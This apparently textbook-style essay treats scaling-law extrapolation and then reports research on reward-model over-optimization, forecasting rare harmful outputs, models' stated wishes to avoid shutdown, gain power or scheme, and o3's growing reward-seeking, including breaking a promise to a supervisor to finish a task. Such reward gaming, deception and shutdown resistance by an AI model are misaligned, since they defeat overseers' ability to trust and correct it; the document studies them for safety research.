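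Bohr's theory also explained things the formula did not address. Physicists had seen only 12 of Balmer's lines in laboratory tubes, while astronomers had seen 33 in the spectra of some celestial bodies. According to the theory, the later lines come from atoms with very wide electron orbits, which are possible only in an extremely thin gas.

A forecast like Delphi's resembles Balmer's prediction of a fifth line, and an exponent calculated from the statistics of text resembles Bohr's constant. But Balmer's formula was more tightly constrained than a scaling law. Its m has to be a whole number, so nobody can adjust it slightly to improve the fit. The formula also has a floor: as m grows, the wavelengths approach 364.56 nanometres but never go below it. The same constant sets the wavelengths of the four visible lines, so Ångström's measurements determined it almost exactly. A scaling law needs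 a separate constant for its floor, which the small runs often leave very uncertain.

Scaling laws also differ from Balmer's formula because they describe a training recipe that developers choose. Developers tune their small runs and may select an architecture partly because it scales smoothly. Temperature and pressure affect which hydrogen lines appear, but experimenters don't choose the wavelengths, and nobody picked hydrogen because its lines were easier to predict. A scaling law's predictions can be as risky as Balmer's, but a success covers only one recipe, whereas Balmer's covered hydrogen both in a laboratory and in a star.

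### The extrapolator's circle

Even a formula with a perfect record might fail on the next case. Norton argues in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that extending a formula requires a fact about the subject that explains why the unseen cases should be like the seen ones. Neither the formula's simplicity nor a lack of counterexamples is enough. Bohr's theory supplied such a fact for hydrogen. Later quantum theory corrected the spectroscopists' rule for predicting new lines by showing which predicted lines certain other elements would not normally produce. An explanation can therefore show where a regularity stops, which a fitted curve can't do.

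The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a related problem the extrapolator's circle. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, illustrates it with aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers have not found this effect in mice. An experiment on people would be unethical. To apply the rat results to people, researchers must know that people resemble rats in the respects that matter. But if they already knew how aflatoxins act in people, they would not need the rat results.

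Steel prefers to compare species at the stages where an important difference is likely. Mice, rats and humans all begin to break down aflatoxins in much the same way, but mice then detoxify the products very effectively, and rats and humans do not. The rat is therefore the better model for humans, and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole process in people. One alternative, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that two species are alike until someone finds a difference. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less about the animals.

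A developer faces the same circularity with neural networks. The forecast assumes that the large network will resemble the small ones in whatever governs the loss, but the developer can't test this assumption before paying to train the large network.

A fixed recipe removes known differences between runs, such as a change of data. But some settings must change as models grow, and researchers have to decide what counts as keeping the recipe the same. The 2020 study used the same number of warmup steps for every model, whereas Delphi uses the same share of each model's training for warmup. Both are fixed rules, and only experience showed which one kept small and large runs comparable. A recipe is therefore a hypothesis about what makes runs of different sizes comparable, and developers can test it only at sizes they can afford to train.

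Two training recipes that differ only in how the final layer's initial weights shrink with width can produce very different large networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference for networks with extremely wide layers. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, training hardly changes the network's internal activations, so it learns no new features, whereas it does learn features if they shrink in proportion to 1/width.

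Simon and colleagues also describe the Discretization Hypothesis, their name for a belief that many theorists share. It holds that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. If so, small and large networks trained with a suitable recipe are coarse and fine versions of the same thing, and extrapolating from small to large depends on that similarity. Nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks some general benefit that they could not get in any other way.

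Repeated successes are stronger evidence here than they would be in toxicology, because developers eventually train the large model and can check the forecast. Marin could check its Delphi forecasts at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, and each of those runs can go into the fit for the next. These results are evidence that extrapolations of a certain length work with a certain training recipe, though a new recipe needs its own record. Any forecast beyond the largest run still relies on simple induction, and Luke Metz's forecast for a wider image classifier failed at that kind of extrapolation.

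Similarity in one respect also doesn't guarantee similarity in another. Mice resemble humans in the first stage of breaking down aflatoxins, but that doesn't show that they resemble humans in the later stages. Likewise, a language model's loss can fall exactly on the predicted curve while the model gets worse at a task.

Looking at the start of the large run may be the closest equivalent to Steel's method. Doing so greatly improved Li and Liu's forecast for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, but by then the developer has already decided to begin the run.

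### Revisions that predict and revisions that only rescue

When a prediction fails, a developer can blame the tuning, the data or the formula, and any of them may be at fault. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, argued that no single result refutes a theory, because its defenders can always add an assumption. We should therefore judge the series of revisions. A revision is progressive if it predicts things that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. To replace the old theory, the new one must also explain why the old one worked.

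Bohr's reassignment of some spectral lines from hydrogen to helium was more than a rescue of his theory, because it followed from the theory. Spectroscopists had attributed these lines to hydrogen, but the lines fitted a Balmer-type formula only with half-integers in place of whole numbers. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which makes the constant in the formula four times larger and turns the halves into whole numbers. The reassignment also implied further series of helium lines in the ultraviolet and infrared.

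The 2022 revision of the scaling exponent, from 0.73 to 0.50, easily passes most of Lakatos's test. The new exponent implied that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, whereas the old one had implied that it was too small. Chinchilla's success supported the new exponent.

Explaining the old result took longer. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, but it mattered little, and other researchers did not identify the main causes until 2024. Their explanation could also be tested, since restoring the old mistakes should bring back the old exponent, and it did. So the revision was progressive from the start, but for two years its supporters had the wrong explanation for the result it replaced.

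When researchers add a break to a broken power law after a failed forecast, the break only describes the failure unless it implies something about other runs. Saying that a run was badly tuned is also an empty explanation until someone finds better settings.

Lakatos held that a new fact counts as progress only if it was improbable given what we knew before. If we already believe that all swans are white, another white swan is no progress. Only some points on a scaling curve meet this standard. At twice the compute, a scaling law and a straight line give nearly the same prediction, so an accurate prediction there is not progress in Lakatos's sense. An accurate forecast of Delphi's largest run could not be taken for granted, because the standard formula, fitted to the same small runs, did much worse than Marin's forecast.

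### The scaling hypothesis and a possible theory

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the broader idea behind scaling. They consider the weak version, that loss falls as a power of compute, falsifiable but uninteresting, because people care about loss only if it is connected to ability. The strong version, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls, interests them more, but they consider it unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

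The weak version is harder to test than they suggest. They put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.35, but Kaplan and colleagues, whose results they cite as support, measured 0.050 for compute. They also say the hypothesis would be false if the loss stopped falling, but a power law with a floor predicts that the loss will almost level off. A test needs a floor, an exponent and a tolerance, and a published forecast for a particular run specifies far more of these than the general hypothesis does. "Uninteresting" is also too strong because engineers, as they acknowledge, rely on these laws to choose the size of a model and its dataset.

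Rushing and Gomez-Lavin have a better objection to the strong version, which is that "larger models will surprise us" is compatible with almost any result. They recommend naming the abilities in advance, using several kinds of score and pre-registering the predictions. They add that a predicted score means little if nobody knows what the test measures. A human IQ test is informative because people's results on different reasoning tasks correlate, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that language models' results lack the corresponding pattern.

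Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about finding an explanation. They argue that a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is forming. It would describe how networks change during training and predict overall quantities such as the loss, much as the theory of gases predicts pressure without tracking each molecule. Their main empirical evidence includes scaling laws. They compare these to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists also found in data before anyone could explain them, and think that a loss this predictable strongly suggests a simple explanation. Norton finds a similar inference about the hydrogen lines plausible, but notes that it relied on further facts that nobody supplied until Bohr did in 1913.

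Simon and colleagues agree that the explanation is missing. They call predicting exponents from first principles a decisive test of any theory of scaling, and say that no existing framework can do it reliably in realistic settings. Theorists also disagree about whether the exponents are simple fractions. Simon and colleagues remark that the measured values do not look like simple fractions, whereas Liu and Gore's theory gives exactly 1/3 for the data exponent.

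Simon and colleagues respond to the claim that decades of theory have failed by arguing that the success of deep learning is recent and that researchers can measure everything inside a network. *Quick paper review*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, calls their paper closer to a manifesto than a neutral assessment and objects that the theory has mostly accounted for results researchers already knew. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as a network grows, but *Quick paper review* argues that engineers could have found those rules by experiment or with toy models.

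That exception matters for extrapolation because such rules help keep small and large runs comparable, but they do not predict the loss. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including the prediction of exponents, and expect that a theory can solve them within the next decade. They do not say how close a predicted exponent would have to be to the measured one to count as a success.

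## A scaling law for an alignment failure: over-optimizing a reward model

Scaling laws usually forecast something developers want, such as a lower loss, but researchers have also fitted one to a failure that occurs when developers train language models on human judgements. People could not judge every response during training, so developers ask them which of two responses they prefer and use the answers to train a reward model, a network that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

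The reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when people would find the answers too long. Training for high scores then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. At first the score and true quality rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

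### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People would have had to make a very large number of judgements, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized responses against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

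They did this in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the system chose "A sponge" with n = 10 and an answer about a tornado with n = 100. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model's parameters to raise the average proxy score.

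Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting model. For each response, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the optimized model's responses, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling they used the formula

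KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the gold score R followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

R is measured from the starting model's average, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, a describes how much optimization helps, and b describes how much the proxy's errors offset that gain. Each constant differs between the two methods.

### Where quality peaks

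Quality peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b)

and the peak score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning,

a − b ln d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1)

and the peak score is b × e^(a/b − 1).

Gao and colleagues published their constants only as points on graphs, so the values here are illustrative. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 or about 147 samples, with a gain of 0.80 standard deviations. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL of 20, with a gain of 0.90. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling does, both to improve the responses and to make them worse, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

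The peak's position is sensitive to the constants. If b is 0.18 instead of 0.20, the best-of-n peak moves from 147 samples to about 380, and the reinforcement-learning peak moves from a KL of 20 to 35. But the curves are flat near the top, so a developer who took 380 samples when 147 were best would lose only about 0.01 standard deviations.

### What was predicted in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula extrapolated well, though they don't quantify the error. They call this "a true advance prediction", and it was a risky one, even though d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The table compares the illustrative best-of-n curve with a rival curve of the reinforcement-learning form, R = d(0.622 − 0.347 ln d), whose constants make the two agree at 10 and 1,000 samples.

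| Samples (n) | KL | d | Best-of-n form | Rival form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Between 10 and 1,000 samples the curves are never more than 0.04 apart, but at 60,000 the gap is 0.17.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing all the curves. They fitted it to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already used the rest to choose the formula. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) made the extrapolations substantially worse. A version with a power of d needed a third constant, and its best fits were close to the logarithm. The chosen formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

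They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. This is a practical gap because the proxy score is what a developer can see in real training.

### Larger reward models and more data

In best-of-n sampling, a and b both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fit every proxy size, and only b changed. In both cases b fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were harder to exploit. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak score for each size of proxy. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance and did not fit the trend.

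More comparisons also helped, but the constants followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the missing relationship. They treat optimization as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, using M comparisons. The gain can then be no larger than

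σ√(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra optimization can raise this limit only until KL reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, optimization can achieve a gain within a constant factor of the limit.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, and a line in ln M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, ln M fit slightly better. For two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better. A line in M explained only 57%, so returns to data clearly diminish very quickly, but the tests barely separate the two best formulas. The theory explains a rise in proportion to d, but not the shape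 of the fall.

### Other methods and repeated rounds

Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested it and two similar methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a curve quadratic in KL, but a curve quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The curve quadratic in d is essentially the best-of-n formula, so the result supports measuring optimization by d but doesn't settle which formula is right.

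Larger models over-optimized less in these tests, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The results are compatible because in direct preference optimization the language model is also an implicit reward model, so making it larger improves it in both roles.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges of creative writing. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, a language model with 8 billion parameters trained against them peaked after about 130 training steps, and one with 4 billion after about 320. This suggests that larger models exploit a judge sooner, though the comparison with the 2022 result is inexact because that result used KL rather than training steps. The paper also found that a judge with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test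 trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce language models of quite different quality. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had conjectured, on weak evidence, that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model during optimization. If a and b stay the same and k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final score rises by bd ln k. The second round therefore adds 0.69bd and the fourth only 0.29bd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model. Over-optimization shrank but did not disappear, and the gains levelled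 off after about three rounds, which roughly agrees with the prediction. But the derivation does not describe the most reliable procedure, which restarted from the original language model each round. When each round continued from the previous one, the language model over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered.

### Quality does not have to fall

Optimizing an imperfect reward model need not lower quality. In the simplest example, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy adds the same constant to every true reward, so it gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves, in which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

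In best-of-n sampling, the effect of increasing n depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true reward is bounded above and below and that the proxy adds an independent error to it. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher proxy score always indicates a better response on average, and quality keeps rising with n. If very large errors are much more common than in a bell curve, the highest scores mostly reflect errors, and quality falls back to the average of unselected responses. Simulations in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) show the same two outcomes.

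Quality does not end up below its starting point in either case. Under the 2022 formulas, by contrast, it falls without limit. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling can do worse than random choice if the errors are largest for the worst responses, but even then a bounded reward cannot fall below its minimum. The formulas must therefore fail at some distance, even if they are accurate over the range Gao and colleagues measured.

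Gui and colleagues also examined tasks with checkable answers, which need no gold model. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. However, these tests used only 32 responses per prompt, while the peak in the illustrative example comes at 147. In a separate test with 256 responses to each mathematics problem, no reward model given both question and answer produced a clear decline. With one given only the answers, the share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

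Developers can also prevent some of the decline. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data and used the lowest of their scores. This eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. Doing so in reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty alone only had the same effect as stopping training early.

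### What the gold model leaves out

Over-optimization also occurs when the training judgements come from people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained language models on the judgements of 16 paid annotators and had people assess the results. Quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. The same happened with simulated annotators who varied in their judgements, but not with a single, very consistent GPT-4 annotator. Coste and colleagues found the decline in best-of-n sampling hard to see until they made 25% of the labels wrong. Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold-model score as better, so the constants they measured may not apply to people, who disagree with one another and with themselves.

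A gold model can also be wrong about quality. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses was an answer about a pothole. It had a gold score of 0.55, while the correct answer, a sponge, had 0.48, so the change from a sponge to a pothole counted as an improvement. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model began with the same line. When they used a different language model to compare the outputs of two training methods, the method that their gold model had scored clearly higher won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

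Even accurate records of people's choices can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The annotators preferred this behavior, so a gold model that matched their judgments perfectly would have scored it highly. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

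The formulas are therefore best regarded as describing how far one reward model departs from a larger one that it imitates, which stands in for human judgement in the laboratory. The failure is real, and the successful test at 60,000 samples shows that it can be regular enough to forecast. But none of these studies has fitted a and b to human judgements at low n and then predicted the decline at high n. The judging would be affordable, since *AlpacaFarm* paid $242 for people to assess one model on 805 prompts, and at that rate ten values of n would cost about $2,400. Generating the responses would cost more. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a data-centre GPU to produce and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

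## Forecasting rare and unwanted behaviour

Over-optimization shows up in the average quality of a model's answers, but some of the behaviour that worries developers most is far rarer. A model might refuse a thousand requests for dangerous instructions and comply with the next one, or deceive people only in situations that no test includes. Researchers have tried to use a small number of queries to forecast such behaviour over many more, small models to forecast it in large ones, and the early stages of a training run to forecast it in later stages.

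### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests, while users of the released model send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that would appear only with the larger number of requests. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This measure distinguishes a query that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts from one that does so once in a billion, whereas testing each query once would probably show no harmful answer from either.

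The worst of n queries is roughly as dangerous as the threshold for the top 1/n of all queries. A test with 1,000 queries can show where the top 1% and the top 0.1% begin. A forecast for 100,000 queries needs the top 0.001%, which lies beyond the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, helps here. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, whatever the middle looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score

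ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for p gives

−ln p = A × n^(−k)

where p is now the forecast for the worst of n queries, and A and k come from the fitted line. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's coding problems has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries.

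Suppose the threshold is one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The formula then gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2.2 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the formula predicts that someone will eventually find a query that causes a failure almost half the time.

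To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions about each. In most tests they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could calculate that directly from the model's token probabilities. They fitted the line to the worst ten queries in samples of 100 to 1,000 and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was by a factor of 900. The rival forecast came from a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries in the sample.

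They also tested for misaligned actions. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that give a model a particular role, such as health assistant. Under each prompt, a model answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

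| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal rival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the worst query produces the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries whose keyword probability exceeds a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead the model to choose a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.10 |

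The third quantity can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sentence, the chance that at least one produces it is 63%.

These errors are far larger than those of loss forecasts. An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. But the probabilities range over many powers of ten, so a forecast within a factor of ten is still useful, and 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. If the average of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method fits a line to only ten points, so it is unsurprising that it usually works but sometimes fails badly.

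The tail method's errors also tend to be overestimates. It put the worst query's probability too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. However, Jones and colleagues found in a related test that the tail method's overestimates grow with the length of the extrapolation. They think that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which is over a thousand times further than their longest test for the worst query.

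In the misalignment tests, the forecast had a smaller advantage over its rival in the cases that mattered most, where the developer had seen no misaligned choice because no test prompt had raised the probability of one above 0.5. In those cases, the forecast probability for the worst system prompt was off by 0.14, against 0.18 for the rival. Over all the questions, the errors were 0.05 and 0.12.

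Most of these tests used one fixed sentence or a multiple-choice answer. Jones and colleagues also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and counted how many contained the keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

These forecasts assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If someone discovers a trick after the release that always works, and one query in 100,000 then uses it, about ten in every million queries will succeed with it, whatever the forecast was. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past use or from a small trial release. That should work for ordinary users, but attackers change their methods in response to the model.

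Under that assumption, the forecasts are risky in Meehl's sense, but they have no stated tolerance for error because Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work.

### From small models to larger ones

A forecast about more queries concerns a model that already exists, but a developer planning the next model would want to know how its inclinations will change with scale. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had language models write 154 sets of test questions, many of which ask whether the model agrees with a statement about its own wishes. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back and more often expressed a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. More training on human feedback strengthened some tendencies, including a stated wish to avoid shutdown.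 Perez and colleagues reported these results as trends, which indicate the direction of change for the next model but not its size.

Held, Hall and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Delphi, fitted curves to the same questions in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025). They trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each, 85 on each of three text collections. They sorted many of Anthropic's question sets into five clusters: self-improvement, influence, self-replication, scheming and incorrigibility. Scheming includes accepting the deception of a user, and incorrigibility includes resisting shutdown or human oversight. For each cluster, they measured the average probability that a model assigns to the answer matching the risky behaviour.

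Their relative scaling law describes how the gap between two test scores changes. If two errors each fall as a power of compute, with exponents β₁ and β₂, then

error₁ / error₂ = γC^(β₂ − β₁)

where γ sets the initial ratio. The gap closes if the first error is the larger one and falls faster. On exam questions the effect was large. For models trained on CommonPile, a collection of openly licensed text, performance in the humanities was 29% worse than in science and mathematics at 10¹⁸ operations and within 5% at 10²⁰.

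The risk clusters moved much less. Self-improvement, influence and self-replication became more likely with scale, and faster on the two collections made mostly of web text. For scheming and incorrigibility, the change for each tenfold increase in compute was as follows, in percentage points:

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
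| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic text) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that scale alone increases the risks tied to ability and influence but not the adversarial ones. They don't report how closely the fitted lines follow the results for these clusters, although they do for ordinary benchmarks, where scale explained 49% to 92% of the variation in loss on nine tasks.

A good fit would mean little, because all the probabilities lie between about 49% and 53%, and a model that ignored the questions would score 50%. Even the steepest slope in the table would lower the probability by only 2.3 points over a millionfold increase in compute. A forecast of no change would be nearly as accurate, so the fitted law is hardly a risky prediction. The differences look larger when one cluster is expressed relative to another, because 49% is almost 8% lower than 53%.

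The largest of these models used about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The models may be too weak for the questions to measure anything, in which case we can infer little about larger models from the flat trend. Their weakness could also explain the apparent conflict with Perez and colleagues, who studied much larger models, some of them trained on human feedback, and found a growing tendency to give answers that favour preserving their goals.

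Averaging over clusters reduces noise, but the split between two kinds of risk also depends partly on which cluster each item is put in. Held and colleagues put wanting to become more intelligent against the creators' wishes under self-improvement, though it could as easily count as incorrigibility. They put acquiring power under influence, and acquiring it discreetly under scheming.

### From early to late in a training run

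The grader that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning may be a reward model or a program, such as a set of tests for code. Either way, the model being trained may come to act on what it believes the grader rewards, regardless of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

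Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and another authority prefers single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave, so the models had nothing to imitate. If r₁ is the rate of double quotes in the first copy and r₂ the rate in the second,

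gap = ln(r₁/(1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂/(1 − r₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The gap is a difference in log-odds, so it can keep growing even when the rates themselves are close to 0% or 100%.

They first tried the method on three models, which they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

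They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones against all three other authorities. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

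The same method worked for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
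| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues expected the gap to widen, and it did, but they predicted only the direction. The comparison with the other authorities makes the test harder to pass, because a general tendency to believe the documents more firmly would have widened those gaps too. Still, nobody fitted a curve or predicted a value for a later stage. Either of two forecasts for the next gap, after an equal amount of further training, would have been a risky prediction. A straight line through the two log-odds gaps gives about 7.7, or roughly 98% against 2%, while assuming that the effect had levelled off gives 4.2.

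Even the direction of the effect may not carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it counts against a general law that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward.

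### Theories of why traits spread

A theory of how training selects behaviour could predict when the effect will occur. Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Attending to the grader can earn reward in all of them, unlike a habit suited to one kind of task. The framework is quantitative, but this prediction again gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

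*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical toy model and adds a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate at the end. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line. This gives a numerical prediction within the toy model. To apply it to a real run, forecasters would have to measure how common reward-seeking reasoning is before training and how varied the training is, then show that the same line holds.

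*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that George Price introduced in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. In a simplified form,

change in a trait's share = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

Suppose 10% of a model's responses flatter the user, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the rest receive 0.5. If each round of training reweights responses in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering responses rises to 11.8% after one round and 41% after ten. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery directly, as long as flattery tends to accompany something it does reward. The paper calls this hitchhiking.

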